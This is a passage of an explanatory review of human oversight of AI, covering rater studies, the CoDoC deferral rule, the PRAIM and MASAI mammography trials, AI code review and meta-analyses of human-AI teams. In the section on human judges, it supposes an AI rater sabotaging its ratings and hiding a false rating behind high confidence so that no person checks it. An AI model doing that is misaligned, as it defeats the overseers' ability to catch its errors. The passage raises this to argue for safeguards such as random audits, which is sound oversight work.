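Neither of the later studies tested the finding about evidence, so they do not contradict it. Their raters saw suggested answers or subtasks that the model had mostly filled in, which resemble the verdicts that misled raters at DeepMind. Shi and colleagues recommend showing evidence without a verdict as a promising next step, particularly for errors the AI makes confidently.

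How much rater skill affects the results is still unclear. All three studies used online workers, and practice made a large difference in the only study that measured its effect. Domain experts might correct many more errors on specialised tasks, though they would cost more and might gain less from the AI's help. The studies also used different models and interfaces, so comparing them cannot show how much each factor contributed.

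### The case for human judges

Jain has since co-founded Sampura Research, a nonprofit that aims to combine people and AI into better judges of AI behaviour. A *judge* here is any person, AI or hybrid system that assesses whether an AI's behaviour is correct and matches human intentions. The philanthropic funder Coefficient Giving has backed Sampura with about $11 million, some of it pledged but not yet paid. Sampura's founders argue that most research on overseeing AI replaces human judges with language models because the models are cheaper and faster, and that developers are therefore neglecting strengths that people will keep for many years.

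Jain and colleagues give three reasons to keep people involved even if AI raters become more accurate overall. AI abilities are uneven, so people may still do better on some kinds of cases. People's values change and new situations arise, so developers will need to ask people what they want. And an AI rater might sabotage its ratings, a danger that institutions have much more experience managing in people.

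The argument from values is persuasive when people judge their own preferences, but paid raters usually judge on someone else's behalf. Shi and colleagues tested how well Sonnet and human raters could identify which reply a user had preferred. Sonnet matched the user's choice 53.4% of the time, and the raters matched it 46.1% of the time. The task may have been unfairly difficult because it left out the earlier conversation. Even so, the result shows that raters' judgments can differ from those of the person they are judging for.

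If an AI might sabotage its ratings, an independent check by people can be worth having even if they make more mistakes than the AI. But the risk of sabotage weakens the argument for using the AI's confidence to decide which cases people check. An AI could hide a false rating by reporting high confidence in it, and the case would never reach a person. A safeguard against sabotage would need another way to choose cases, such as random audits or a signal that the AI cannot control.

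### Inconsistent judges and stronger models

One objection is that human judges are inconsistent. The early raters in the fact-checking study were each right only about three quarters of the time, and a team cannot train or evaluate a system well on judgements that depend on who makes them.

Majority voting corrected some of the raters' errors. When raters had quotations, their individual accuracy on the 280 hard sentences was 75.1%, and their majority vote was right 84.5% of the time. Five raters with that individual accuracy and fully independent errors would have reached about 90%, so voting achieved roughly two thirds of the possible improvement. It also multiplied the human work, which is a serious drawback for a method meant to save attention.

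Voting is less helpful when there is no agreed answer. Reasonable people may disagree about whether a reply is culturally biased or whether a chatbot encourages unhealthy dependence. A majority then shows which view is most common among the raters, and a different group might have a different majority view. If developers improve their judges by optimizing them for scores on a fixed benchmark, they may also build the benchmark's choices and mistakes into the systems those judges train.

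Another objection is that AI will improve until human judges can no longer help. The three studies already show how quickly this can happen. Xu and colleagues dropped simple factual questions because GPT-5-mini was right on 98.3% of those in the test portion. Shi and colleagues struggled to find safety benchmarks that current models had not nearly solved, and the models in their main tests were not the strongest available.

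Jain and colleagues reply that people's role may change rather than disappear. People could write the rules that AI judges apply, or test the judges instead of rating every answer. Shi and colleagues add that people may be able to check work they could not have produced themselves if AI supplies evidence, tests or small steps that are easy to verify. But most of the help in these studies made people less likely to catch the AI's errors. The reply depends on forms of help that researchers have not yet shown to work with systems more capable than any human expert.

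Progress will also become harder to measure. All three studies needed trusted answers to decide who was right when people and AI disagreed, and Jain and colleagues acknowledge that experts may eventually be unable to supply those answers. Researchers could then see that a person had overruled the AI, but not whether doing so had corrected an error or introduced one.

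## Breast screening and software review in practice

In breast screening, unlike in most of the experiments so far, later events help show which unquestioned answers were wrong. When radiologists clear a woman who has cancer, the tumour often becomes apparent within a couple of years. An *interval cancer* is one diagnosed between a clear scan and the next screening round. Screening is also the main field test of routing, because AI already helps decide how much human attention each scan receives.

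In most European programmes, two radiologists read every woman's breast X-rays. They can refer doubtful cases to a consensus meeting, and they *recall* a woman for more tests if suspicion remains. Only about six women in 1,000 turn out to have cancer, so radiologists spend most of their time on normal scans. Researchers judge a screening method by its *sensitivity*, the share of cancers it detects, and its *specificity*, the share of healthy women it clears.

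### CoDoC: a deferral rule tested on past records

*Enhancing the reliability and accuracy of AI-enabled diagnosis via complementarity-driven deferral* (Dvijotham, Winkens and colleagues, 2022) describes CoDoC, a deferral system that works with an existing diagnostic AI. *Nature Medicine* published a later version of the paper in 2023. The diagnostic AI scores each scan for how likely disease is, and a small second model uses that score to choose between the AI and the clinicians. If it chooses the clinicians, they read the scan in the usual way, without AI. Otherwise the AI's answer stands and nobody reads the scan.

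The second model learns from past cases for which the developers have the AI's score, the clinicians' decision and the true diagnosis. Suppose a score z is above the AI's cut-off, so the AI would recall the woman. Deferring helps if she is healthy and the clinicians would clear her, and does harm if she has cancer and they would miss it. If λ is the weight given to sensitivity and 1 − λ the weight given to specificity, the advantage of deferring at that score is

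A(z) = (1 − λ) · f(z, cleared | healthy) − λ · f(z, missed | cancer).

Here f(z, cleared | healthy) is how often healthy women in the records had a score near z and were cleared by the clinicians, and the other term is the equivalent for missed cancers. Below the cut-off, the gain from deferring is instead the cancers that clinicians would find, and the loss is the healthy women they would recall. CoDoC defers wherever the advantage is positive. Because cancers are rare, it smooths the frequencies so that a few cases don't determine the rule.

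The main test used the records of 25,856 British women, 414 of whom had a confirmed cancer within 39 months.

| | Sensitivity | Specificity | Human readings per woman |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two readers, with a third opinion if needed | 67.6% | 96.1% | 2.1 |
| AI alone | 64.9% | 93.9% | 0 |
| CoDoC, deferring to the two-reader process | 68.3% | 96.9% | 0.7 |
| CoDoC, deferring to the first reader only | 64.4% | 96.5% | 0.15 |

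CoDoC did better than both the radiologists and the AI alone when it deferred to the two-reader process, and it used a third of the usual readings. The improvement over the radiologists was mainly in false alarms, which fell from about 39 to 31 per 1,000 healthy women. These figures imply a reduction of about 20%, although the paper's summary gives 25%. The difference in sensitivity was about three cancers. Deferring to one reader saved far more work but would have missed about 13 more cancers than the two-reader process.

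Dvijotham and colleagues also tested CoDoC with five commercial systems that look for signs of tuberculosis in chest X-rays, using records from 23,954 people in Bangladesh. It reduced false alarms with three of the systems, but not with the two most accurate. They then fitted a much more flexible rule directly to the test cases. Even with this unfair advantage, it barely improved on those two systems. Better training of CoDoC could not have solved the problem, because the two systems' scores did not separate out the cases where radiologists would do better.

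Past records cannot show how radiologists would behave if a hospital used CoDoC. The radiologists in the British records read every scan, knowing that most were normal. With CoDoC, they would see only about a third of the scans, all selected by a machine, and might read them more carefully or be more willing to recall women. The simulation assumes that their decisions would stay the same.

Moving CoDoC to a new hospital also requires new records. The AI was trained on both British and American scans, but it was less accurate on records from an American screening centre that was not in its training data. CoDoC still outperformed both the AI and the local radiologists, but only after the researchers refitted the deferral rule using 8,783 local cases with known outcomes. This is evidence that the rule can be adapted to a change someone has already measured, but not that it can detect a new kind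 of failure.

### PRAIM: normal tags and a safety net

The German PRAIM study tested AI in everyday screening of 461,818 women at 12 sites (Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues, 2025, *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening*). For each scan, radiologists chose whether to use a viewer with AI support.

The software tagged the least suspicious 57% of scans as normal, and radiologists could see the tag before opening the scan. For the most suspicious 1.5%, it used a *safety net*. The radiologist first read the scan without help, and if they judged it unsuspicious, an alert marked the worrying area and prompted them to look again. The remaining scans had no tag or alert. Two radiologists still read every scan, and either could send it to a consensus meeting.

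The researchers compared women for whom at least one reader had used the AI viewer with women for whom neither had. After statistical adjustment, radiologists found 6.7 cancers per 1,000 women in the AI group and 5.7 per 1,000 in the other group. Recall rates were similar, at 37.4 per 1,000 with AI and 38.3 without it. More than half of the additional cancers were *in situ*, meaning they had not spread into surrounding tissue. Some of these cancers would never have caused harm, so finding them can lead to unnecessary treatment.

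The safety net showed 2,233 alerts, and radiologists changed their decision after 1,077 of them. In those 1,077 cases, 204 women had cancer. Eisemann and colleagues write that screening would otherwise have missed these cancers, but the other radiologist reading the same scans might have caught some of them. Only follow-up can show whether the radiologists were right to reject the other 1,156 alerts.

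The two groups of scans differed because radiologists chose when to use the viewer. Some radiologists read the normal-tagged scans in the AI viewer, then switched to their old software for the rest. The old software had better zoom and made consensus meetings easier. The researchers learned of this habit during data collection and had to change their analysis plan.

The study adjusted for which radiologists had read each scan and whether the AI had classed it as normal. This made a large difference. Before adjustment, recalls were higher with AI, at 44.5 per 1,000 compared with 38.4 without it. Simulations and a placebo analysis supported the method, but radiologists may have had other reasons for choosing a viewer, and no adjustment can correct for unrecorded reasons. Some of the study's authors work for Vara, the company that makes the software.

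### MASAI: one reader or two

Random assignment avoids this selection problem. In the Swedish MASAI trial, a computer randomly assigned 105,934 women either to AI-supported screening or to the standard two readers without AI. The AI gave each scan a risk score from 1 to 10. One radiologist read scans scored 1 to 9, and two read those scored 10 (Lång, Josefsson and colleagues, 2023, *Artificial intelligence-supported screen reading versus standard double reading in the Mammography Screening*).

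Radiologists could see the score while reading. For scores of 8 to 10, they could also display marks on suspicious areas after first looking at the scan without them. They were told to recall any woman whose scan was in the riskiest 1%, unless the finding was an obvious false alarm.

Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues (2025) report the screening results for the whole trial in *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer detected in the Mammography Screening*. Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026) report the later cancers in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening with standard double*. The numbers of interval cancers below are calculated from the rates in the second paper.

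| | AI-supported screening | Two readers without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Women analysed | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
| Recalls that found no cancer | 772 | 765 |
| Readings by radiologists | 61,248 | 109,692 |
| Interval cancers | about 82 | about 93 |

AI-supported screening found 29% more cancers per woman with 44% fewer readings and almost no change in false alarms. The interval cancer rate was 12% lower, but the data are compatible with anything from a 35% reduction to an 18% increase, which is within the 20% increase the researchers had decided beforehand to accept. The trial is therefore good evidence that fewer readings did not cause a large rise in missed cancers, but not that AI prevented interval cancers.

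Screening with AI found 76 more cancers, but only 11 fewer appeared between screenings. Random assignment should have put about the same number of tumours in each group, so most of the extra cancers probably would not have caused symptoms before the next screening. Radiologists might have found some at a later screening, when treatment could have been harder, while others might never have caused harm.

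The reported sensitivity was 80.5% with AI and 73.8% without. Sensitivity is the number of cancers found at screening divided by that number plus the interval cancers, so finding either a harmful or a harmless tumour raises it. Some details are reassuring. Hernström and colleagues found no increase in the lowest grade of in situ cancer with AI. Gommers and colleagues counted 38 interval cancers larger than two centimetres with AI and 48 without, though they present this as a description, not a statistical test.

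The trial tested all parts of the AI-supported procedure together, so the extra cancers detected may be due to the marks, the visible scores, the recall instruction or the second reading of risky scans. Lång and colleagues showed the scores partly to make use of people's tendency to follow AI. They expected low scores to reduce recalls of healthy women and high scores to reduce missed cancers. The procedure worked much better than showing radiologists an AI's probability did in the laboratory experiment, but it is not possible to tell from the trial which difference was responsible.

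The results also depend on the setting. The study used one AI system and one type of X-ray machine, and radiologists at a single centre read all the scans. Most of the 16 radiologists were highly experienced, and only those with more than two years of experience could read scans alone.

### Suspected disease and likely AI error

MASAI gave a second reader to scans that were likely to show cancer, which is different from finding scans that the AI was likely to misjudge. The safety analysis by Lång and colleagues, covering the first 40,000 women in the AI group, shows where the cancers were:

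| AI risk score | Readers | Women | Cancers found | Cancers per 1,000 women |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | Two | 2,875 | 208 | 72.3 |
| 8–9 | One | 6,351 | 30 | 4.7 |
| 1–7 | One | 30,464 | 6 | 0.2 |

If the AI worked alone, recalling every woman with a score of 10 and clearing everyone else, it would recall 2,667 women in whom radiologists found no cancer. A second reader of the scans scored 10 can help prevent such false alarms, so routing by suspicion also directs human attention to that kind of AI error.

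The two approaches conflict when the AI misses a cancer. The AI would have missed the 36 cancers with scores of 1 to 9, and scans with those scores got only one reader. Giving less human attention to scans with lower scores is a reasonable way to find the most cancers with limited time, but it offers little protection against the AI's blind spots.

PRAIM's safety net uses AI to check the radiologist, alerting them when they may have missed something. Two Swedish studies also used AI scores to select cases for follow-up. *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* describes how the ScreenTrustCAD study sent scans with high AI scores to a consensus meeting even if both radiologists had cleared them. In *AI-based selection of individuals for supplemental MRI in population-based breast cancer screening*, women whom radiologists had cleared could join a trial of additional MRI scans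 if their AI score was in the top 6.9%. These designs can correct human errors, but a cancer with a low AI score would not trigger either of them.

Of the three main systems, only CoDoC tries to estimate whether the AI or the clinicians are more likely to be right, but it uses only the AI's score. If one in 5,000 scans with very low scores shows a cancer, CoDoC must hand over all the scans in that range or none. Finding the one cancer would require information that the score does not reflect.

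Women sometimes supply such information. In MASAI, a lump or other symptom that the woman had reported was the reason for 114 of the 440 recalls among scans scored 1 to 9, but only 11 of the 416 recalls among scans scored 10. Reported symptoms can warn of a cancer even when the AI is confidently wrong, but only if the cancer causes symptoms.

### What protects the scans marked normal

In both MASAI and PRAIM, the main protection for a scan that the AI classified as normal was a radiologist who still read it. This protection takes a lot of radiologists' time. Lång and colleagues assume that a radiologist reads about 50 scans an hour. At that rate, finding each cancer among scans with scores of 1 to 7 took about 100 hours of reading.

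Eisemann and colleagues therefore calculated what would have happened if nobody had read the scans tagged as normal. Readings would have fallen by 57%. Recalls would have been 15% lower than without AI, whereas in the study they were about the same. Detection would still have been 16.7% higher than without AI, compared with 17.6% in the study. The loss is small because radiologists in the AI group found only 20 cancers among the 154,891 scans tagged as normal.

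However, those 20 include only cancers that radiologists found, so the calculation leaves out any that both the AI and the radiologists missed. Follow-up over two to three years should reveal many of these. Readers who have seen a reassuring tag might also be more likely to miss a cancer that the AI missed.

PRAIM offers an imperfect test of that possibility, because the software also analysed the control group's scans:

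| Scans the AI classed as normal | Read with AI viewer | Read without AI viewer |
|---|---|---|
| Scans | 154,891 | 107,164 |
| Sent to a consensus meeting | 5.2% | 5.1% |
| Led to a recall | 1.2% | 1.1% |
| Cancers found | 20 | 25 |
| Cancers per 100,000 scans | 13 | 23 |

Radiologists using the AI viewer found 20 cancers, but would have found about 36 at the control group's rate. Complacency could explain this gap and is worth investigating, but the comparison doesn't prove it. These radiologists referred just as many normal-tagged scans to consensus meetings, which suggests that they were still looking for problems. Chance alone would produce a gap this large about 6% of the time. And because radiologists chose which viewer to use, the two groups may have contained different kinds of scans.

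PRAIM had another protection that a more automated programme would lose. In more than half of the AI group's cases, only one of the two radiologists used the AI viewer, so the other could catch what the first had missed without being swayed by it. In MASAI, a woman with a low score had only one reader, who knew the score was low.

Results for interval cancers suggest that much depends on that reader. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading* (2026) applied two versions of MASAI's AI to past Norwegian scans. The version used in the trial gave its top score to 87.1% of the cancers radiologists had found at screening, but to only 45.0% of interval cancers. The remaining cancers had lower scores, so in MASAI a single reader would have checked those scans.

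A newer version gave the top score to 93.5% of the cancers found at screening and 44.5% of the interval cancers. It therefore improved on the cancers that radiologists already caught, but not on those they missed. Some interval cancers are not visible on the earlier scan, so a second reader would not have found all of them. Earlier studies that Lång and colleagues cite found that 20% to 30% of interval cancers looked highly suspicious on that scan.

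Random audits of unflagged cases are a weak safeguard here because cancer is rare. At the rate in MASAI, 3,000 scans with scores of 1 to 7 would contain, on average, fewer than one cancer that a radiologist would find. Follow-up through cancer registries covers every woman and does not depend on a second radiologist recognising what the first one missed. Comparing interval cancers at each AI score between the two groups would show how well a single reader protects women with low scores. The AI did not score the control group's scans during the trial, but the researchers planned to store the trial's scans for later analysis.

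Neither MASAI nor PRAIM had a group in which AI worked alone. They can show that radiologists with AI did better than two radiologists without it, but not that radiologists with AI did better than AI alone. They therefore do not establish complementarity. CoDoC made both comparisons, but only on past records.

Another study of past records suggests that AI alone could compete with a human reader. *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* (2026) tested Google's system on 115,973 British mammograms with 39 months of follow-up. The AI detected 54.1% of cancers with a specificity of 94.3%, while the first human reader detected 43.7% with a specificity of 95.2%. The researchers then ran the system on 9,266 current cases at 12 sites, without letting it affect care, and had to recalibrate its cut-offs because the data had changed. In a programme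 where nobody reads the scans marked normal, such a change could go unnoticed at first and alter which women's scans a radiologist reads.

### Code that nobody reads

Software companies face a similar choice about which work people should review, but finding out what reviewers missed can be harder. The company that He and colleagues studied had about 3.1 times as many code changes by the end of the study period as in early 2025, but only 1.5 times as many reviewers. It handled the difference mostly with automated review. The share of changes that an AI tool reviewed rose from about 19% to 84%, while the share that any person reviewed fell from 89% to 68%.

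Given the growth in volume, these percentages imply that the number of changes with no human review rose about ninefold. People also read less closely. The share of changes with a written comment from a human reviewer fell from about 39% to 21%. The typical reviewer still commented on about three changes a month, but approved about twice as many without comment as before.

Reviewers showed little sign of giving AI-written changes special priority. After accounting for the author, month and size of a change, He and colleagues found that AI-written changes were about as likely as others to receive a human review. They received about 9% more comments and took about 20% longer to go from the first human review to approval. By the end, about 90% of changes were AI-written, so reviewers could no longer use that label alone to decide where to look.

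Late in the study, the company began sending some changes through AI review and automatic approval. This is a form of routing because it determines which changes people can skip. The study shows that this can relieve pressure on reviewers, but it doesn't show how many defects the system lets through or whether the changes left for people are the ones where they can help most.

The rate of reversals was steady, and a second measure of quality also showed no sign of a problem. In the two weeks after an AI-written change, its author was no more likely to submit a bug fix than a new feature in the same part of the codebase. He and colleagues take this as evidence against a sudden drop in quality, but warn that these measures miss defects, service failures and code that will be hard to maintain. Someone also has to notice a fault before reversing the change that caused it, so if fewer people read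 the code, a low number of reversals may partly mean that fewer people are finding faults.

The distinction between suspicion and likely AI error also applies to code. An AI reviewer can direct a person to a line that looks faulty. If it finds nothing, its approval works like a "normal" tag in breast screening, and a defect it overlooked may reach customers without anyone reading the code. Because language models often share mistakes, an AI reviewer may be especially likely to overlook errors made by an AI programmer. In the earlier experiment with highlighted code, programmers benefited when a tool marked the right places, but the best highlights came from other people's corrections.

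He et al. recommend that companies decide in advance which changes may skip human review, and monitor the code that people no longer read. A company could monitor this code by sending a random sample of automatically approved changes to a careful reviewer. It could also record whether a person or only an AI reviewed each change, then trace later failures to the changes that caused them. To compare two routing systems fairly, it could assign changes to them at random, as the MASAI trial did with women, and count the defects that emerge over the following months.

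## What pooled studies say about human-AI teams

The screening trials and the code-review records each cover a few systems in one line of work, while a meta-analysis pools many experiments to estimate an average effect and look for conditions that change it. Vaccaro and colleagues' 2024 meta-analysis of human-AI teams screened 5,126 papers and found 74 that reported scores for the human alone, the AI alone and the two together. These papers described 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Many experiments tested several arrangements or outcomes, so the analysis had 370 comparisons.

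### The average effect

Some experiments measured accuracy, others time or quality. To put them on one scale, Vaccaro and colleagues used Hedges' g, which expresses a difference between two averages in standard deviations of the participants' scores:

g ≈ (team's average − better party's average) / standard deviation,

with a small correction for experiments with few participants. The better party is whichever of the human and the AI scored higher on average in that experiment. If people's accuracy had a standard deviation of 10 percentage points, a g of −0.2 would mean that the team was two points less accurate than the better party. By convention, 0.2 is a small effect, 0.5 a medium one and 0.8 a large one.

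| Team compared with | Comparisons | Average g | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human alone | 370 | +0.64 | 0.53 to 0.74 |
| Better of human and AI | 370 | −0.23 | −0.39 to −0.07 |
| Better party, decision tasks | 336 | −0.27 | −0.44 to −0.10 |
| Better party, creation tasks | 34 | +0.19 | −0.09 to 0.48 |
| Better party, AI stronger alone | 249 | −0.54 | −0.71 to −0.37 |
| Better party, human stronger alone | 121 | +0.46 | 0.28 to 0.65 |

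AI helped people on average, but an organisation that knew in advance whether the human or the AI was better would usually have done better to use that one alone. This comparison is slightly biased against teams, because it sets the team's score against the higher of the two individual scores, which is partly luck when the human and the AI are about equally good.

In a decision task, such as checking whether an AI's answer is right, people choose among options or give a number. In a creation task, they produce something open-ended, such as a text or an image. The gain on creation tasks could be due to chance, but the difference between the two kinds of task was statistically significant. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest the difference arises because creation tasks contain routine parts that a person can leave to the AI, whereas in most of the decision tasks the person and the AI each made the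 whole decision and the person then picked one.

### Why the stronger party matters

The hotel-review and bird experiments by Cabrera and colleagues show the pattern with an AI that was equally accurate on both tasks:

| | Human alone | AI alone | Team |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% |
| Bird identification | 81% | 73% | 90% |

Suppose a person accepts the AI's answer on a random share w of the cases and uses their own on the rest. If the AI is right a share a of the time and the person a share h, the team's expected accuracy is

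w · a + (1 − w) · h,

which can never be higher than the better party's. The result for hotel reviews is what this formula gives if people followed the AI on about 78% of reviews without regard to whether it was right. No value of w gives 90% on the birds, so people there must have been choosing well between the AI's answers and their own.

Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better at a task are also better at judging when to trust the AI. That would explain both results, but comparing two tasks can't establish it. The bird and hotel-review tasks differ in many ways, and some participants also saw descriptions of the AI's weak spots, which were easier to act on in the bird task.

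Because results depend on whether the human or the AI is stronger, the overall average also depends on which tasks researchers chose and is not a constant of human-AI teamwork. The AI was stronger in 249 of the 370 comparisons, or 67%. Weighting the two subgroup averages by their numbers of comparisons gives about −0.21, close to the published −0.23. By the same rough calculation, the average would be positive if the AI had been stronger in fewer than about 46% of the comparisons.

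### Limits of the pooled experiments

Vaccaro and colleagues attribute 97.7% of the variation in results across experiments to something other than sampling error. In 140 (44%) of the 315 comparisons that measured accuracy on decision tasks, the team outperformed both the human and the AI working alone. The average result is therefore a poor guide to whether a particular team will succeed.

Many of the AI systems were old or simple, and the search for studies ended seven months after the release of ChatGPT. Teams lost most with "shallow" models, the simpler kind of machine learning (−0.59), and showed almost no loss with deep neural networks (−0.02). In 65 comparisons, the researchers made up the AI's answers instead of using a working system. Results also improved over time, from −0.56 for experiments published in 2020 to +0.11 for those from the first half of 2023. *Confirmation bias* (2025)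 notes that the experiments from 2022 and 2023 show no overall effect. Possible reasons for the improvement include better models and better-designed experiments.

The tasks were also mostly simple. In about 85% of the comparisons, people chose from a fixed set of options, and some experiments measured accuracy on as few as 15 images. The meta-analysis also leaves out work that neither a person nor an AI could do alone, because it required a score for each working alone.

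The use of lay participants is a less convincing explanation for the losses. Online crowdworkers took part in 164 of the 370 comparisons, but the average effect was −0.23 for both experts and non-experts. Experts may still behave differently on real cases, where they know the setting and bear the consequences.

One referee of an early draft raised a more basic objection in a report that Nature Human Behaviour released in its *Peer Review Information*. The referee argued that organisations keep people involved mainly to guard against rare, serious errors, which average performance does not capture. Suppose an AI makes 20 errors in 1,000 cases, and two of those errors are each 50 times as harmful as the others. A team catches those two but makes 30 ordinary errors. A meta-analysis of accuracy would rate the team as worse than the AI, even though the team's errors do 30 units of harm and the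 AI's do 118.

Vaccaro and colleagues accepted the point. In response, they reported how the teams compared with humans alone and recommended measures that give more weight to more serious errors. But they could not tell how serious the errors were in experiments that had recorded only accuracy, so the meta-analysis does not show whether the teams prevented the worst ones.

The study grew from 25 papers in the early draft to 74 because the editors asked for a broader review. A referee also objected to the term "weak synergy" for a team that merely beats the human, since a person with a search engine would also qualify, so the paper uses "human augmentation" instead.

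### The three experiments that divided the work

The pooled studies provide the least evidence about routing. In nearly all of them, a person received the AI's advice and then made the decision. Only three experiments, with four comparisons in total, divided the work between the person and the AI in advance. The average effect across those comparisons was +0.22, with an interval from −0.42 to 0.87, which is compatible with a moderate loss or a large gain.

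The three also divided the work differently. In one, physical therapists reviewed an AI's analysis of a patient and gave the AI feedback, and the AI then made the assessment. These assessments were right 93% of the time, compared with 75% for therapists alone and 87% for the AI alone. In another, people edited summaries drafted by an AI. The edited summaries scored 5.5 out of 7, compared with 5.8 for summaries that people wrote themselves.

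Of the 106 experiments, only an image-classification experiment by Hemmer and others in 2023 tested routing, where each case goes entirely to the human or the AI. It used the deferral rule, with no penalty for asking the human. Although the AI was more accurate than the human, the team did better than either. It was right on 84% of images, compared with 67% for the human and 75% for the AI.

### Missing potential or wasted potential

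A human-AI team can perform worse than its better member alone because the weaker member may have something to add in only a few cases, or because the team may fail to use many such cases. Hemmer and colleagues' framework distinguishes these two causes.

They give an example with 25 cases, in which the AI is wrong on 13, the human on 15, and both on five. The AI is the more accurate of the two, so the team could improve on it by at most 13 cases, which they call the *complementarity potential*. On eight of the 13 the human is right, and the team needs only to pick the human's answer. This *inherent* potential equals the oracle router's gain. The other five are the *collaborative* potential, which no router can reach because the human and the AI would have to work out an answer that neither had alone.

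Suppose the team makes nine errors, four fewer than the AI. It might have used the human's right answer in three of the eight cases where only the human was right, and solved three of the five that neither could solve alone, but got two wrong that the AI had right. The net gain of four doesn't show the five right human answers that the team failed to use or the two new errors.

Hemmer and colleagues applied this accounting to two experiments. One was the house-price experiment, in which only about half of the 101 participants saw the photograph that the AI lacked. The table gives average errors in dollars:

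| | Without photograph | With photograph |
|---|---|---|
| Human alone | 251,282 | 200,510 |
| AI alone | 163,080 | 163,080 |
| Team | 160,095 | 148,009 |
| Inherent potential | 42,995 | 61,970 |
| Share of it used | 34% | 45% |

With the photograph, people could contribute more, and they used a larger share of what they could contribute. But more than half of the inherent potential still went unused, and people lost about $12,800 of the gain by making some estimates worse.

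The other experiment compared two image classifiers on 15 images, which the researchers had picked so that each classifier alone was wrong on 26.7% of them. One classifier was ordinary. The other, the complementary one, had learned from human answers as well as correct ones, so that it would do well where people do badly. Teams made errors on 24.7% of images with the ordinary classifier and 14.6% with the complementary one. On the full test set, however, the complementary classifier alone was wrong on 33.8% of images, compared with 26.7% for the ordinary one. The experiment shows how much it can help a team when the classifier and the people make different errors, but a developer might have to accept a less accurate classifier to get that benefit.

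In both experiments the AI was stronger than people alone, and the teams with the photograph or the complementary classifier still clearly beat it, so such teams can succeed despite their negative average in the pooled results. For most of the pooled experiments, we can't tell whether teams lacked the potential to beat the AI or failed to use it, because the meta-analysis used average scores and did not record how much human and AI errors overlapped. Hemmer and colleagues caution that their participants always saw the AI's advice, and that delegating cases might give different results.

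Gonzalez, Donahue and colleagues (2026), in *Toward a science of human–AI teaming for decision making*, look for the causes of wasted potential in how teams organise their work. They divide that work into reasoning, memory and attention, plus the rules that coordinate them, and ask which parts people and AI should each do. For attention, they propose that AI should do the constant routine monitoring, because people tire and miss ordinary signals, and that people should handle ambiguous and novel cases. A lender might let software score every loan application and have an officer decide the borderline ones. They also call for explicit confidence thresholds below which a case goes to a person.

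On this account, the average is poor because most experiments gave both parties the same job and left the person to sort out the disagreements. That fits the pooled data, but Gonzalez and colleagues synthesize earlier research and report no new test. They cite the 2024 meta-analysis for the claim that teams do best when people actively question the AI, although the meta-analysis did not measure how much people questioned the AI. A confidence threshold would also miss errors the AI makes with high confidence. Gonzalez and colleagues acknowledge that much of the evidence comes from laboratories and small or early deployments.

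### Whether people could learn when to trust the AI

Another explanation is that the experiments gave people little chance to learn. In *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human—AI synergy*, Berger, Burton and colleagues (2025) reexamined the same 74 papers and found that the typical study had 30 trials, no practice and no feedback on which answers were right. Only ten papers gave such feedback in any condition.

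The average g was +0.12 with feedback and −0.17 without it, though neither figure was clearly different from zero. The difference was larger when the AI explained its answers. Explanations were associated with a clear loss without feedback (−0.31) and a gain with it (+0.30), though the gain was uncertain because it came from only 24 comparisons. Feedback gives people the right answer after each case, so they can learn which explanations to believe.

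None of the studies varied feedback while keeping everything else the same, so something else about the ten may explain their better results. Feedback is also hard to supply in the work that most needs checking. For example, a radiologist may wait two years to learn that a scan she cleared showed cancer.

### Studies with language models

The 2024 meta-analysis provides little evidence about today's chatbots. Vaccaro and colleagues filled that gap in October 2026 with *AutoAnalysis*, which shares almost no studies with the earlier work. AI agents searched the literature, screened 15,495 records and extracted results from 420 papers.

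| | 2024 meta-analysis | *AutoAnalysis* |
|---|---|---|
| Team compared with human alone | +0.64 | +0.53 |
| Team compared with better party | −0.23 | −0.35 |
| 95% interval for the comparison with the better party | −0.39 to −0.07 | −0.52 to −0.18 |

The overall findings have hardly changed. The intervals overlap widely, so the figures don't show that teams have become worse, but nothing in them suggests that the improvement up to 2023 continued. The comparison with the better party uses only the small minority of results that included the AI alone, and those experiments may be unusual. Because *AutoAnalysis* accepts only peer-reviewed papers, many of the models in it are probably well behind current ones. The agents may also have missed studies or misread numbers. *AutoAnalysis* checked 30 papers at each stage and describes this as a sanity check.

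A new finding is that human-AI teams performed better, relative to the better of the human or AI alone, when the two did separate parts of the task (p = 0.031). In 2024 there were too few such experiments to tell. The finding is exploratory, since it was one of many comparisons. It also combines different ways of dividing work, such as splitting one case into subtasks. It supports further tests of routing but is not itself a test of routing.

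Individual experiments with language models can still show a benefit from teaming. In *Quantifying Human-AI Synergy* (2026), people answered 55.5% of questions correctly on their own, and people working with GPT-4o did better than GPT-4o alone. They also improved on questions that the AI could not solve alone, which copying its answers would not explain. In a conversation, a person can ask for a missing step or point out a mistake, and so may achieve some gains from collaboration that a router cannot.

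### From whole tasks to single cases

The finding that teams gain when the human is stronger does not directly apply to routing, because the meta-analysis sorted whole tasks by average score, while a router has to sort the cases within a task. In the 2023 routing experiment, the AI had the higher average score. Teams usually lose on such tasks, but this one gained nine points because people received the images on which they were likely to do better.

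If the pattern also held within tasks, people given well-chosen cases could see the AI's advice and do better than either party alone. Suitable cases can exist, since the fact-checking study found a set among the AI's low-confidence answers. It is less certain that people would use advice well on such a set. They might be stronger there only because the AI is so weak, say by 55% to 45%, whereas the stronger party in the bird experiment was good at the task. People who are right on 55% of hard cases may be no better at recognising good advice than the people who were right on 55% of the hotel reviews.

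Researchers could examine this with experiments they have already run. They would sort the cases by the AI's confidence, find a group on which unaided people did better than the AI, and check on fresh cases from that group whether people with the AI's advice did better than both unaided people and the AI. That requires the answers to each case, which Berger and colleagues report few studies have made public.
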